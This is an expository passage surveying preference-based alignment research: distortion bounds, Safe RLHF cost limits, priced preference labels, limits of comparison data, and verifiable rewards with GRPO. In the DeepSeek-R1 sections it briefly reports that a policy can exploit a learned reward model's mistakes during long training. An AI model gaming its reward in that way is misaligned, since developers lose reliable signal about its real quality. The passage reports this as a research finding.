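| Sharpness $s$ | Chance of picking a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for RLHF and DPO without a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The limit rises with $s$ because sharper choices reveal less about how strongly users feel. If users always clicked on the response they liked better, a mild preference would produce the same clicks as a strong one.

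Nash learning, which looks for a policy that no other policy beats, achieves the lowest possible distortion with or without a limit on how far the policy may move from the starting model. The results for RLHF and DPO are worse, and with such a limit their distortion can grow exponentially with $s$. In the example that proves this, most comparisons involve a popular response that the starting model almost never writes. The scores of the other two responses depend on how each does against the popular one. A tiny minority that loves one of them can give it the higher score, even though the other is worth far more on average. The trained policy has to stay near the starting model, so it can't switch to the popular response, and it chooses the worse of the other two.

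That example depends on comparison data that differ greatly from the starting model's own responses. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether RLHF does as badly when the pairs come from the starting model, so collecting comparisons on that model's responses is a sensible precaution. They also analyze one prompt at a time and assume that a utility of 1 means the same for every user.

These are worst cases, and real losses may be much smaller. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, simulated one comparison per person from human ratings of four coffees and used held-out ratings to measure utility. Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28 for the group that did worst. A method that can give different groups different responses reduced this to 1.08.

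If a college chatbot knew which students had low incomes, it could give them the aid information and give other students different content. The average value would be 0.28, compared with 0.20 for the best single response. Brodkey and colleagues' method also works when groups overlap, such as low-income students and rural students. The amount of data it needs grows slowly with the number of groups, but doubles if the smallest group is half the size. The designer has to define the groups in advance, and the system has to know who belongs to each one during both training and use. The guarantee is strongest for groups whose members share a favourite response. If members disagree, the same worst-case limit can apply within the group.

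### Separate labels for each goal

A designer who knows the goals in advance can ask annotators about each one separately. In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), annotators first check each response against 14 categories of harm and mark it safe only if it poses no risk in any of them. They then rank responses to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If the prompt asks how to become a serial killer, a well-organised answer might rank higher for helpfulness and a refusal higher for harmlessness, and the dataset includes both rankings.

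Separate questions also made the labels more consistent. Annotators agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference. In spot checks, researchers approved at least 90% of the separate labels but fewer than 80% of the overall ones. *BeaverTails* (2023), which also used separate labels, found no significant correlation between a response's helpfulness score and its safety label, so a helpfulness score can't replace a safety check.

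Dai and colleagues trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings. Comparisons alone don't set a zero point for the cost scores, so the researchers added the safe and unsafe marks to the training loss. This pushes the costs of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it, so a limit on cost reflects the annotators' judgments of what is safe.

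Training maximises helpfulness while keeping the average cost below a limit. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes the quantity to maximise as

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x,y) - \lambda\,(c(x,y) - d)\,\big],$$

where $r$ is the helpfulness score, $c$ is the cost and $d$ is the limit. The weight $\lambda$ rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. At any moment this is a weighted sum, but the designer sets the limit and training finds the weight.

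Human evaluators judged 53.1% of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small language model, to be harmful before this training and 2.5% after three rounds of it. They also rated the final model as more helpful than the original. The researchers added new attack prompts after the first round, so the method of combining the goals didn't produce the whole improvement. For a more direct comparison, the researchers collected overall preferences on the first-round responses and trained a model on those. It became more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than with separate labels.

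They also tried seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. The lowest and highest sacrificed one goal to the other, and the moderate weights of 1 and 2 still did worse than the adjustable weight, with GPT-4 as the judge. But seven values are a coarse search, and in the idealised problem a fixed weight equal to the final $\lambda$ would give the same policy. The adjustable weight's clearest advantage is that developers don't have to guess it. The drawback is that the method involves training three models, and *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) cites the large amount of memory and computing it needs as a problem.

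### A limit on the average

Dai and colleagues wanted every response to stay below the cost limit, but reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they limited the average cost instead. Suppose 90% of responses have a cost of −1 and 10% have a cost of 9. The average is zero, so the policy meets a limit of zero even though one response in ten is harmful.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) adds a test on prompts held back from training. The method trains the model with a stricter limit, estimates its average harmfulness score on the held-back prompts, and releases it only if the upper end of the confidence interval is acceptable. In a single trial at each of five limits, Safe RLHF failed the two strictest and the new method met all five. The stricter limit didn't make responses less helpful.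 On 100 prompts, GPT-4 judged the new method's response more helpful 55 times and Safe RLHF's 30 times.

A separate experiment allowed the method a 10% chance of returning an unsafe model, and none of its 30 trials produced one. With so few trials, a true failure rate of up to about 10% is still plausible.

The guarantee covers the average cost according to the cost model, on prompts like those in the test. If users start wording harmful requests differently, the guarantee may no longer hold. Chittepu and colleagues also left out the loss terms that use annotators' safe and unsafe marks to fix the meaning of zero cost. Their cost scores come from comparisons alone, so a limit of zero has no fixed connection to what annotators consider safe. A designer who wants that connection should keep the marks in the training loss.

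*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes several other successors. One constrains the whole distribution of costs, which can handle rare, very harmful responses better than constraining the average cost can. Another removes the reinforcement learning step, as DPO does. The paper's own method leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off while the model writes a response. This makes the trade-off easier to change later, but the method still depends on the reward and cost scores.

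### Writing down the trade-off

The 14 harm categories are a simple form of explicit rule, and a rubric extends this to a longer list of criteria. Rules let annotators judge one response at a time, so the verdict doesn't depend on the other responses in the pool. The designer can also write a rule for combining the verdicts. For example, any safe response could rank above any unsafe one, and helpfulness could decide between two safe ones. A program can then turn the separate labels into overall comparisons, and the share of annotators working on each goal no longer affects the trade-off.

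The rule still depends on the accuracy of the model that applies it. Dai and colleagues' cost model correctly classified responses as safe or unsafe 95.6% of the time in the first round, but only 85.9% in the third, after the team had added prompts designed to provoke harmful answers.

Turning the rule into comparisons also brings back a problem with one-sided results. If safe responses win every time, no finite score gap fits best, so the size of the gap depends on when training stops. Setting the penalty directly, for example at 100 points for an unsafe response, is clearer. But training would still favor adding a 1% risk of harm to gain 2 points of helpfulness, because that risk lowers the average score by only 1 point. The designer therefore has to decide what rate of harmful responses is acceptable and count how often the trained model produces them.

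## What a win does not say about importance

Even with one goal and one perfectly consistent annotator, comparisons can leave out how much each preference matters to the designer. Suppose a developer can release one of two models. Model 1 answers a tax question correctly but writes a dull poem, while Model 2 gets the tax question wrong but writes a lovely poem. Ana runs an accounting service and Ben runs a greeting-card company. Both prefer the correct tax answer and the lovely poem, so they would label the responses identically. But Ana needs Model 1 and Ben needs Model 2. A training method that uses only the comparisons has to return the same model to both, so one of them gets the wrong model.

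Whitfill and Slocum (2025) use this argument in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* to prove that no such method can always find the model a designer prefers, however many comparisons it has. The proof assumes that the better answer wins every comparison.

A win does not show how much better the preferred response is. Ana and Ben might choose the same winners even if Ana values the correct tax answer 10 points more than the wrong one and the lovely poem 1 point more than the dull one, while Ben puts those gaps at 1 point and 10 points. The gaps can be compared across prompts only if a point is worth the same on every prompt, though each prompt can have its own zero point.

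There is some evidence that, in real training, improving a model on some prompts makes it worse on others. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 held-out comparisons during a DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the comparisons ended with a higher loss than they started with. The training may not have generalised to some of those prompts, so the figure doesn't prove that the model had to get worse on them to improve on the others.

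### Asking for a price

One remedy is to measure the strength of each preference directly. Whitfill and Slocum hired five labellers to state the most they would pay to get the better response in a pair instead of the worse one. The labellers made over 25,000 judgements on pairs from Anthropic's public dataset and from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. They reported that naming a price added roughly 6–10% to the time each pair took. Money also has a meaningful scale, since $5 is five times $1, whereas a response rated 5 out of 5 isn't five times as good as one rated 1.

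To use the prices, the researchers changed DPO's loss. For a winner $y_w$, a loser $y_l$ and a stated price $w$, the new loss is

$$\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_l\mid x)} - w\right)^2.$$

The first two terms are the reward gap that DPO computes from the model's own probabilities, and training now moves that gap towards the price. They also prove that a reward model fitted to enough accurate prices leads to the best available model, provided that an extra dollar is always worth the same to the person naming the price.

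The labellers never had to pay, so the prices may not be accurate. Whitfill and Slocum cite economists' findings that stated and actual payments don't differ greatly. If labellers overstate every price by the same percentage, the choice of model doesn't change. It could change if they overstate prices more for some kinds of improvement than for others, for instance because paying to avoid a harmful answer sounds responsible.

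Only one labeller priced each pair in the training data. On a small shared set, the labellers' "congruence" was about 67%, though the researchers don't say whether this refers to the choice of response or to the price. To put everyone on the same scale, the researchers divided each labeller's prices by their standard deviation. That works if the labellers see similar mixes of prompts. If one priced only spelling corrections and another only corrections to dangerous advice, the division would give both sets the same spread and hide most of the difference in importance.

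The prices seem to carry information. In one high-priced pair, the losing response was just a spreadsheet error code. Both responses in one low-priced pair explained the term "nuclear family" adequately. The model trained on prices predicted the prices of held-out pairs with a 56% smaller squared error than the model trained with DPO, though part of that advantage may come from having learned the typical size of a price.

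Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the distribution of prices contradicts the Bradley-Terry model because it is more peaked than a logistic curve. This evidence is weaker, since the model assumes logistic noise when people judge the same pair repeatedly but doesn't require the gaps between different pairs to follow any particular distribution.

### Whether the prices improve the model

In the first of three experiments, the researchers used two models that differed on only three prompts. Labellers compared and priced the responses to each prompt, then said which model they preferred overall. Training could only change the weight on each model. If each model gives one fixed answer per prompt, DPO favours the model that wins more of the three prompts, and the new loss favours the one with the larger total price.

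Choosing by prices picked the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, and choosing by wins alone did so in 83.3%. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases. Choosing by prices was right in 44 of those and choosing by wins in 16. These add up to more than 48 because either choice counted as right when the labeller was indifferent.

This is the most direct test of the idea, but it probably overstates the benefit, because the researchers piloted several designs and expanded this one after seeing promising results. The same labellers also gave both the prices and the overall verdict, so some may have based the verdict on the prices they had just written down.

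The second experiment simulated labels by using a reward model to score pairs of chatbot responses. DPO received only the winner of each pair, while the new method received the exact difference in score. The new method's trained model averaged 50% higher than DPO's on the same kind of score. It also did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO's model did after more than 14,000. The researchers infer that cardinal labels would be worth collecting even at ten times the cost, but the simulated labels contained no human error, so the inference doesn't follow for prices that people state.

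In the third experiment, the researchers trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on the human prices. The first five rows of the table show how often the trained model's implied rewards agreed with the labeller on held-out pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged how important each difference was and whether it concerned substance or style.

| Measure | DPO | Trained on prices |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs equally | 51.1% | 51.6% |
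| Pairs weighted by stated price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs weighted by Claude's importance rating | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The new method did better on the costly differences and worse on style, which fits the theory. But most of these figures are close to chance, and some are below it. On Arena-Hard, 55% more wins means about two more per 100 prompts. The results also depend heavily on $\beta$. The new method's figure for all pairs was 65% at $\beta = 0.01$ and 34% at $\beta = 0.25$, where DPO did equally badly. The case for collecting prices therefore rests mostly on the proof and the small first experiment, since the full training runs didn't produce a good model with either method.

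### A compromise that loses to the specialists

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, study the same gap in the data for systems that can answer in several ways. Suppose a model can use strategy A, B or C but can't tell three prompts apart, so it has to use the same strategy on all three.

| Strategy | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total value | Comparisons won |
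|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 67% |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 33% |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 50% |

C is worth the most in total but is never the best answer to any prompt. A beats it narrowly on the first two prompts, and those two wins outweigh C's large win over A on the third. The Bradley-Terry fit scores A about 0.47 higher than C. At $\beta = 0.1$ and with equal starting probabilities, the trained model would use A about 99% of the time.

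A also beats each of the other strategies on two of the three prompts, so choosing the strategy that no other beats would again select A. No other way of counting wins would reliably identify the right choice. If C were worth only 0.1 on every prompt, the rankings would stay the same, but C's total would be 0.3 and A would be the right choice.

The problem disappears if the model can distinguish the prompts. It can then use A on the first two and B on the third, for a total of 3.0, and this choice requires only the best answer on each prompt, not the sizes of the gaps. Rankings are therefore enough when the model can give the best answer to every prompt without making its answer to another prompt worse. A strong penalty for moving away from the starting policy can bring the problem back, because the sizes of the gaps then determine which prompts justify the largest changes.

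The result of each answer also has to be certain. Suppose a coding agent can make a quick repair that works 90% of the time and otherwise deletes the user's data, or a slow repair that always works. A quick success is worth 1 and a slow one 0.8. If deletion is worth 0, the quick repair averages 0.9 and is the better choice. If deletion is worth −10, the quick repair averages −0.1 and is the worse choice, even though the order of the three results is the same. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction between tasks with certain and uncertain outcomes. To compare the two repairs directly, an annotator has to know the odds, not just how each attempt turned out.

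### How large the loss can be

Zhao and colleagues assume that a pretrained model already contains a set of strategies and that further training only changes which one it uses for each prompt. They also assume there are far more possible prompts than strategies or internal states, so the model can't tailor its strategy to every prompt.

Under these assumptions, they prove that for any pretrained model and any method of learning from comparisons, there is some goal on which the method does badly. On that goal, the best model that training could have produced does better by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. This holds even with unlimited, error-free comparisons collected during training. The result doesn't depend on the disagreement between users that Gölz and colleagues studied, because a single annotator can supply all the labels.

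A simplified version of the proof shows where the loss comes from. Suppose a model has 100 strategies and can't tell any prompts apart. The prompts fall into ten equal groups, each with a different favourite strategy. The trained model must use at least one of those ten favourites no more than 10% of the time. Suppose that one is the seventh group's favourite, and let it be worth almost 1 on that group's prompts, where every other strategy is worth almost 0. On all other prompts, every strategy is worth about 0.01. Tiny differences between the nearly equal values keep each group's ranking the same as before.

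Always using the seventh strategy would be worth $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.109$ on average. The trained model gets at most $0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.019$, so the best model is 5.7 times better. With 10,000 strategies and 100 groups, the same calculation gives a factor of about 51.

The values in the proof are chosen after the method's behaviour is known, so the proof doesn't predict the loss on an ordinary task. The bound also becomes trivial if the model has about as many internal states as prompts. A language model can easily tell a poem from a tax question, so the theorem matters more for prompts that look alike when the model starts to answer but need different treatment, such as two maths problems, only one of which contains a trap.

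### Penalising a second look

Zhao and colleagues' main example of a compromise strategy is backtracking, in which a model stops partway through its reasoning, checks a step and perhaps starts again. This takes longer and is wasted when the first attempt was right, but it sometimes corrects a wrong one. Models often fail to identify when it is needed. In DeepSeek R1's answers to ten reasoning problems, Zhao and colleagues found that most of the backtracking corrected no error, though another model classified the backtracking and the researchers only lightly checked its classifications.

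To test whether comparisons would discourage backtracking, researchers took 50 competition maths problems and 50 questions from LiveBench, a broader benchmark. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote ten answers to each. The researchers then looked for pairs of correct answers in which only one backtracked. Gemini 2.0 Pro simulated the annotator, choosing the better answer under either standard labelling instructions or a very short prompt.

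| Questions and instructions | Prefers backtracking | Prefers the direct answer |
|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, standard | 41% | 52% |
| LiveBench, short | 30% | 70% |
| Maths, standard | 22% | 78% |
| Maths, short | 6% | 94% |

These pairs compared the shortest direct answer with the longest answer that included backtracking, so length could explain part of the result. When the researchers used the shortest answer of each kind, the direct one still won 56% to 78% of the time. A 56% win rate is hard to distinguish from an even split, since even with 50 pairs the standard error would be 7 percentage points.

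Both answers in every pair were correct, so the experiment left out the cases in which backtracking pays off. Including them may not change the outcome. Suppose direct answers are right on 80% of problems, and backtracking is right on those and another 10%. When both are right, the annotator prefers the direct answer 78% of the time. When only one is right, the annotator picks it, and when both are wrong, the annotator guesses. Backtracking then wins only

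$$0.8\times0.22 + 0.1\times1 + 0.1\times0.5 = 33\%$$

of the comparisons. Even if backtracking never led to a wrong answer, it would win only 38%. At $\beta = 0.1$ and from an even start, training on the 33% would make the model answer directly over 99.9% of the time, with an accuracy of 80% instead of 90%.

Zhao and colleagues didn't train a model on these choices or test human annotators, so their experiment shows a plausible way for preference training to suppress backtracking but doesn't measure how often this happens. A designer who already knows that backtracking helps can tell annotators not to penalise it, but can't do the same for useful strategies that nobody has identified yet. Training on checked answers doesn't rely on annotators' taste, but it's only possible where there is a way to check the answers.

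### Reading importance from inconsistent choices

Real annotators make mistakes and change their minds, and the Bradley-Terry model uses these inconsistencies to estimate the size of the reward gap between two outputs. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) presents a method based on this, with a proof. The developer has people compare a new output with a fixed reference output many times, then converts the average result into a reward using the known relation between reward gaps and choice rates. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then use the reward. The number of comparisons depends on how hard the reward function is to learn, not on how long the agent trains. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) also proved guarantees for comparisons collected in advance, provided the data cover the relevant outputs well.

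In the example with three strategies, noise in the annotators' choices even leads to the right result. Suppose annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model, with the values in the table as scores. On the first two prompts, A leads C by only 0.1, so annotators choose A 52.5% of the time. On the third, C leads by 0.6, so they choose C 64.6% of the time. Averaged over the three prompts, C wins 53% of the time against A and 61% against B, so it correctly ranks first. But if more careful annotators noticed A's small advantage on the first two prompts more than about three times in four, A would win overall again and the developer would choose the worse strategy.

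Wang and colleagues state that the best policy can be impossible to determine when the relation between gaps and choice rates is unknown, even if there are only two candidates for it. The same is true if people always pick the better output.

Zhao and colleagues add that comparisons may carry no information about importance if an answer's chance of winning is instead its value divided by the sum of the two values. An answer worth 0.9 then beats one worth 0.1 in 90% of comparisons, and so does an answer worth 0.009 against one worth 0.001. The first gap matters a hundred times more, but the win rates are the same. For this kind of noise, they prove a worst-case loss that grows in proportion to the number of strategies rather than to its square root.

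The main practical difficulty is that choice rates reflect how easy a difference is to notice, which can have little to do with how much it matters. Whitfill and Slocum compare an obvious spelling mistake with dangerous medical advice. A response with either flaw loses nearly every time to one without it. If both lose 99% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model gives both flaws a score gap of 4.6, and more data won't separate them. If the medical error is instead a wrong dose that annotators miss so often that the correct answer wins only 60% of the time, its gap is 0.41, and the spelling mistake appears about eleven times as serious.

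Even when the rates differ, measuring them takes many labels. Suppose the corrected spelling wins 99% of the time and the safe advice 99.9%. If each pair were compared 100 times, the corrected spelling would win every comparison 37% of the time, and the safe advice 90%. Most datasets contain only one comparison per pair, so the reward model has to estimate each pair's rate from other pairs that look similar, and the estimated importance depends on how it groups them. Pooling annotators with different preferences adds another error, and *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows that more data doesn't remove it from a standard fit.

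### Other signs of a strong preference

People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference, and recording their response times requires no extra effort from them. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) reports that response times add information mainly when preferences are strong, when one option nearly always wins and choice rates are least useful. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) combines response times and choices in a loss designed so that small errors in modelling the times don't bias the learned rewards.

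Some annotators are slower than others, and long texts take more time to read. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore compare response times only within similar groups, such as one annotator's labels. Their method sorts the comparisons in a group from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give the faster ones larger score gaps. In simulations with artificial response times, it matched the Bradley-Terry model's accuracy using 61% to 83% of the data.

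Speed can mislead in the same way as choice rates, though. An annotator may spot a spelling mistake in a second but need several minutes to check a dose. Sorting that annotator's labels by time would then put the spelling mistake ahead of the dose.

A designer can instead ask about importance directly. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025), annotators say which of two preferences is stronger rather than giving numerical scores. If the two preferences concern different prompts, they can say whether correcting the dose matters more than correcting the spelling. One answer only ranks the two corrections, so it doesn't show whether the dose outweighs a hundred spelling mistakes. Many answers together constrain the relative sizes of the gaps in utility. Kaufmann and colleagues note that, under reasonable assumptions, a full ranking of these gaps determines the utilities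 up to their zero point and unit.

### Adding a few scores

Designers don't need to replace every comparison with a score. In *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain*, Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues (2019) studied elections in which the organiser knows every voter's ranking and can also ask each voter a few questions about how much they value the candidates. Zhao and colleagues apply this work by treating prompts as voters and strategies as candidates.

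For each voter, the method finds the lowest-ranked candidate worth at least a certain fraction of the favourite. It then assigns that candidate's value to every candidate ranked at or above it. In the example, with a fraction of one half, C counts for 0.9 on each of the first two prompts, because C is worth at least half as much as A, while B is not. On the third, C is worth more than half as much as B, so it counts for 0.6. C wins with a total of 2.4, the highest of the three.

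Amanatidis and colleagues repeat the search with different fractions. This keeps the worst-case loss below a constant factor, however many candidates there are. The number of questions per voter grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of candidates. With 100 candidates, that square is about 44 (using base 2), though the theorem leaves out a constant multiplier. The guarantee still holds, with a looser constant, even if the answers are wrong by a constant factor, such as two. A version with questions such as "is this at least three times as good as that?" also works if each voter's values add up to 1.

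The theorem still requires questions about every prompt, but when there are only a few strategies, a random sample of prompts is usually enough. Suppose the three prompts in the example represent three equally common kinds of prompt, and an annotator accurately scores A and C on 100 random prompts. The average difference is 0.13 in C's favour, with a standard error of 0.033, so those 200 scores will almost certainly show that C is better. Thousands of extra comparisons would only confirm that A wins more often. If errors in the scores are as likely to favour A as C, they would raise the number of scores needed, but a random sample would still be enough.

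Random sampling works badly when the important prompts are rare. If dangerous errors occur on one prompt in 1,000, a sample of 100 prompts will include none of them 90% of the time. The designer should also score prompts chosen for their high stakes and weight them by how often they occur in use. Zhao and colleagues suggest the extra labels could flag especially poor responses or record how strong a preference is.

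To train on the mixture, a developer can use Kaufmann and colleagues' loss, which becomes the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss for any comparison without information about strength. The developer could also use a few priced pairs to rescale an existing reward model, if those pairs show that a score gap of 1 is worth 10 cents on poems and $50 on medical questions. Rescaling doesn't fix errors within one kind of prompt, such as a missed dose that scores too close to the right one.

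### Calling small differences ties

Annotators can give some information about the size of a difference without using numbers. Zhao and colleagues suggest telling them to call a tie unless one response is significantly better. If that means a difference of more than 0.2, A and C tie on the first two prompts, and C beats A on the third. Counting each tie as half a win, C wins 67% of its comparisons, A 50% and B 33%, so training favours C.

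Counting small differences as ties is harmful when they add up. Suppose A is better than C by 0.1 on nine prompts out of ten, and C is better than A by 0.6 on the tenth. A is ahead by 0.3 in total, but with the same threshold the nine small differences become ties and C wins. Allowing ties also doesn't separate large differences from those just above the threshold, so a win over an answer that omits a paragraph may count the same as a win over one that gives a fatal dose. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend coarse ties only for the narrow set of tasks where success is close to pass or fail.

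## Tasks whose answers can be checked

If the right answer to a maths problem is 42, an answer of 42 is right whatever it is compared with. Two answers can both be right or both be wrong, but a pairwise comparison always produces a winner, even when the answers are 41 and 43.

If a model succeeds 5% of the time, both attempts are wrong in 90.25% of random pairs and both are right in 0.25%. Even an annotator who can always recognise a right answer must therefore decide 90.5% of comparisons on something other than correctness. In general, if the model is right with probability $p$, exactly one attempt is right in $2p(1-p)$ of pairs, which is never more than half.

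Those other comparisons still influence training. Suppose half of the attempts have a tidy layout, whether or not they are right, and the annotator picks the tidier attempt when correctness doesn't settle the choice. In pairs with one tidy and one untidy attempt, the tidy one wins about 95% of the time. A reward model that can recognise a tidy layout but can't do the maths would predict those choices with 95% accuracy, and would score tidy attempts about 3 points higher than untidy ones. It would have learned no mathematics even though the annotator never made a mathematical error, and a developer who tested it only on held-out comparisons might conclude that it worked well.

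### Training on checked answers

A verifiable reward comes from a program that checks each answer. The model writes several answers to a problem, and the program either compares the final number with the known answer or runs the code against tests. Answers that pass get a fixed reward and the rest get nothing. A reinforcement learning algorithm then makes the passing answers more probable, usually with the same penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) points out that this avoids the cost of collecting preferences and the need to train a reward model.

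*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open language models, named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The models' developers applied RLVR after DPO, using about 30,000 prompts, half of them maths problems and half instructions with constraints that a program could check. A passing answer received 10 points. The report credits earlier work that had used the same idea for maths or code alone.

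The method became much better known through *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which the AI company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero without first showing it any demonstrations. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), turned each answer's reward $r_i$ into an adjustment by comparing it with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}.$$

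A positive $A_i$ makes the answer more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the adjustments are as follows.

| Right answers out of 16 | Adjustment for each right answer | Adjustment for each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

(In the first and last rows the formula gives 0/0, which software treats as zero.) When every answer is wrong, scoring by correctness favours none of them, whereas a comparison would still promote one. A larger group is more likely to contain a right answer. At a 5% success rate, 56% of groups of 16 contain at least one.

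R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. This shows that checked answers can be enough for a large gain, but not how preference comparisons would have done, because there was no version trained on them. DeepSeek didn't use a learned reward model on reasoning tasks because it had observed that a policy can exploit such a model's mistakes during long training, and because retraining the reward model to correct them takes a lot of computing and complicates the process.

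*Tulu 3* reports a small test that supports this choice. Adding a reward model's scores to the verifiable reward on grade-school maths problems lowered the model's performance on those problems and made its average across other benchmarks noisier. The gains from RLVR were modest, because DPO had already produced a capable model. The 8-billion-parameter version improved from 84.3% to 87.6% on grade-school maths and from 42.0% to 43.7% on competition maths, while its average safety score fell from 87.2 to 85.5.

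### Pairs with a right and a wrong answer

A developer can also keep comparisons and pick the winners by whether their answers are correct. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) had the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model write 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 grade-school maths problems. They paired solutions that reached the right answer with solutions that didn't, trained the model on the pairs, and repeated the process with the improved model. A human-written solution served as the winner for any problem the model never solved, and problems it solved every time produced no pairs.

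DPO with a second loss term that directly rewards giving the winning solution a high probability raised accuracy from 55.6% to 73.1% after one round and 81.6% after four. Ordinary DPO on the first round's pairs reached only 61.8%, less than the 63.5% from training on the human-written solutions. On harder competition problems, accuracy rose from 12.5% to 20.8% with the extra term, while ordinary DPO left it at 12.4%.

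The extra term matters because DPO's loss depends only on the gap between winner and loser. Suppose two solutions each start with a probability of 10%. If the right one falls to 5% and the wrong one to 0.1%, the gap widens and the loss falls, even though the right solution is now half as likely. The total probability of all other solutions, right or wrong, rises from 80% to 94.9%. In training, Pang and colleagues found that the winners' probabilities fell under ordinary DPO and rose once they added the term.

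Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) made a more direct comparison on programming contests in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*. They trained the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama either with reinforcement learning on test results or with DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect programs. On CodeContests, the hardest benchmark, a model could write 1,000 programs per problem, try them on the public tests and submit ten.

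| Training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 15.2% |
| DPO on the dataset's programs | 0.0% |
| DPO with repeated rounds | 3.2% |
| Reinforcement learning on test results | 22.4% |

After DPO training, the model wrote many meaningless scraps of code. Xu and colleagues explain this with an example of three responses, where the only comparison puts the first above the second. DPO's loss is lowest whenever the policy gives the second zero probability, so a policy can fit the data perfectly while giving the third response 90% of the time. Reinforcement learning limits this drift because the model writes new answers during training, and the penalty for moving away from the original model applies to those too.

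The 2024 experiments show that correct labels aren't enough to make standard DPO work, but even the 0.0% result doesn't rule out every method that uses pairs. The experiments left out the added loss term that helped Pang's team so much. Reinforcement learning also needed careful tuning. On the introductory problems of a second benchmark, it solved 18.0% in a first attempt with small batches and 44.4% in an improved version, compared with 38.6% for training on demonstrations alone. With a 7-billion-parameter model, even the improved version did no better than demonstrations.

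### What each reward improved in later models

Newer evidence comes from DeepSeek's final model, R1, which the company measured between stages of training. The first reinforcement learning stage concentrated on reasoning problems with checkable answers. The last stage mixed those problems with general requests, and the final 400 of its 1,700 steps also used a reward model trained on 66,000 comparisons made by another DeepSeek model. The table shows scores before and after each stage.

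| Benchmark | First stage | Last stage |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 59.0 → 74.0 | 78.1 → 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 57.5 → 63.5 | 64.6 → 65.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (which response a judge prefers) | 50.1 → 55.8 | 62.1 → 87.6 |
| ArenaHard (which response a judge prefers) | 77.0 → 73.2 | 75.6 → 92.3 |

Checked answers mainly improved maths and code, and the stage that included comparisons mainly improved how well a judge rated the responses, though a programming-contest rating also rose from 1,746 to 2,029 in that last stage. DeepSeek had collected its comparisons using ArenaHard's prompt format, so part of the gain on that benchmark may come from training on very similar judgements. The company stopped after 400 steps because longer training on the preference reward could lead the model to exploit it.

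This is a record of one model's development, not a controlled test, but it suggests that the two kinds of feedback serve different purposes. Many developers now use both. For example, the Olmo 3 models whose variety Karouzos and colleagues measured were trained with DPO before reinforcement learning. Research continues on both methods. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a growing literature on variants of GRPO, and *LegalDrill* (2026) cites several papers from 2024 and 2025 which suggest that repeated rounds of DPO on fresh pairs can improve reasoning. When correctness provides the labels, both methods depend on a reliable check.

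### Tests that reject correct work

Even a simple check of a number can go wrong. *Tulu 3* reports that models often put a correct final answer in an unexpected format, and that looking for the answer in three ways instead of one sometimes raised a model's measured score by up to 10 percentage points. Using the stricter check as a training reward would have taught the model the format along with the maths, which does little harm, but a test that demands something nobody asked for does more.

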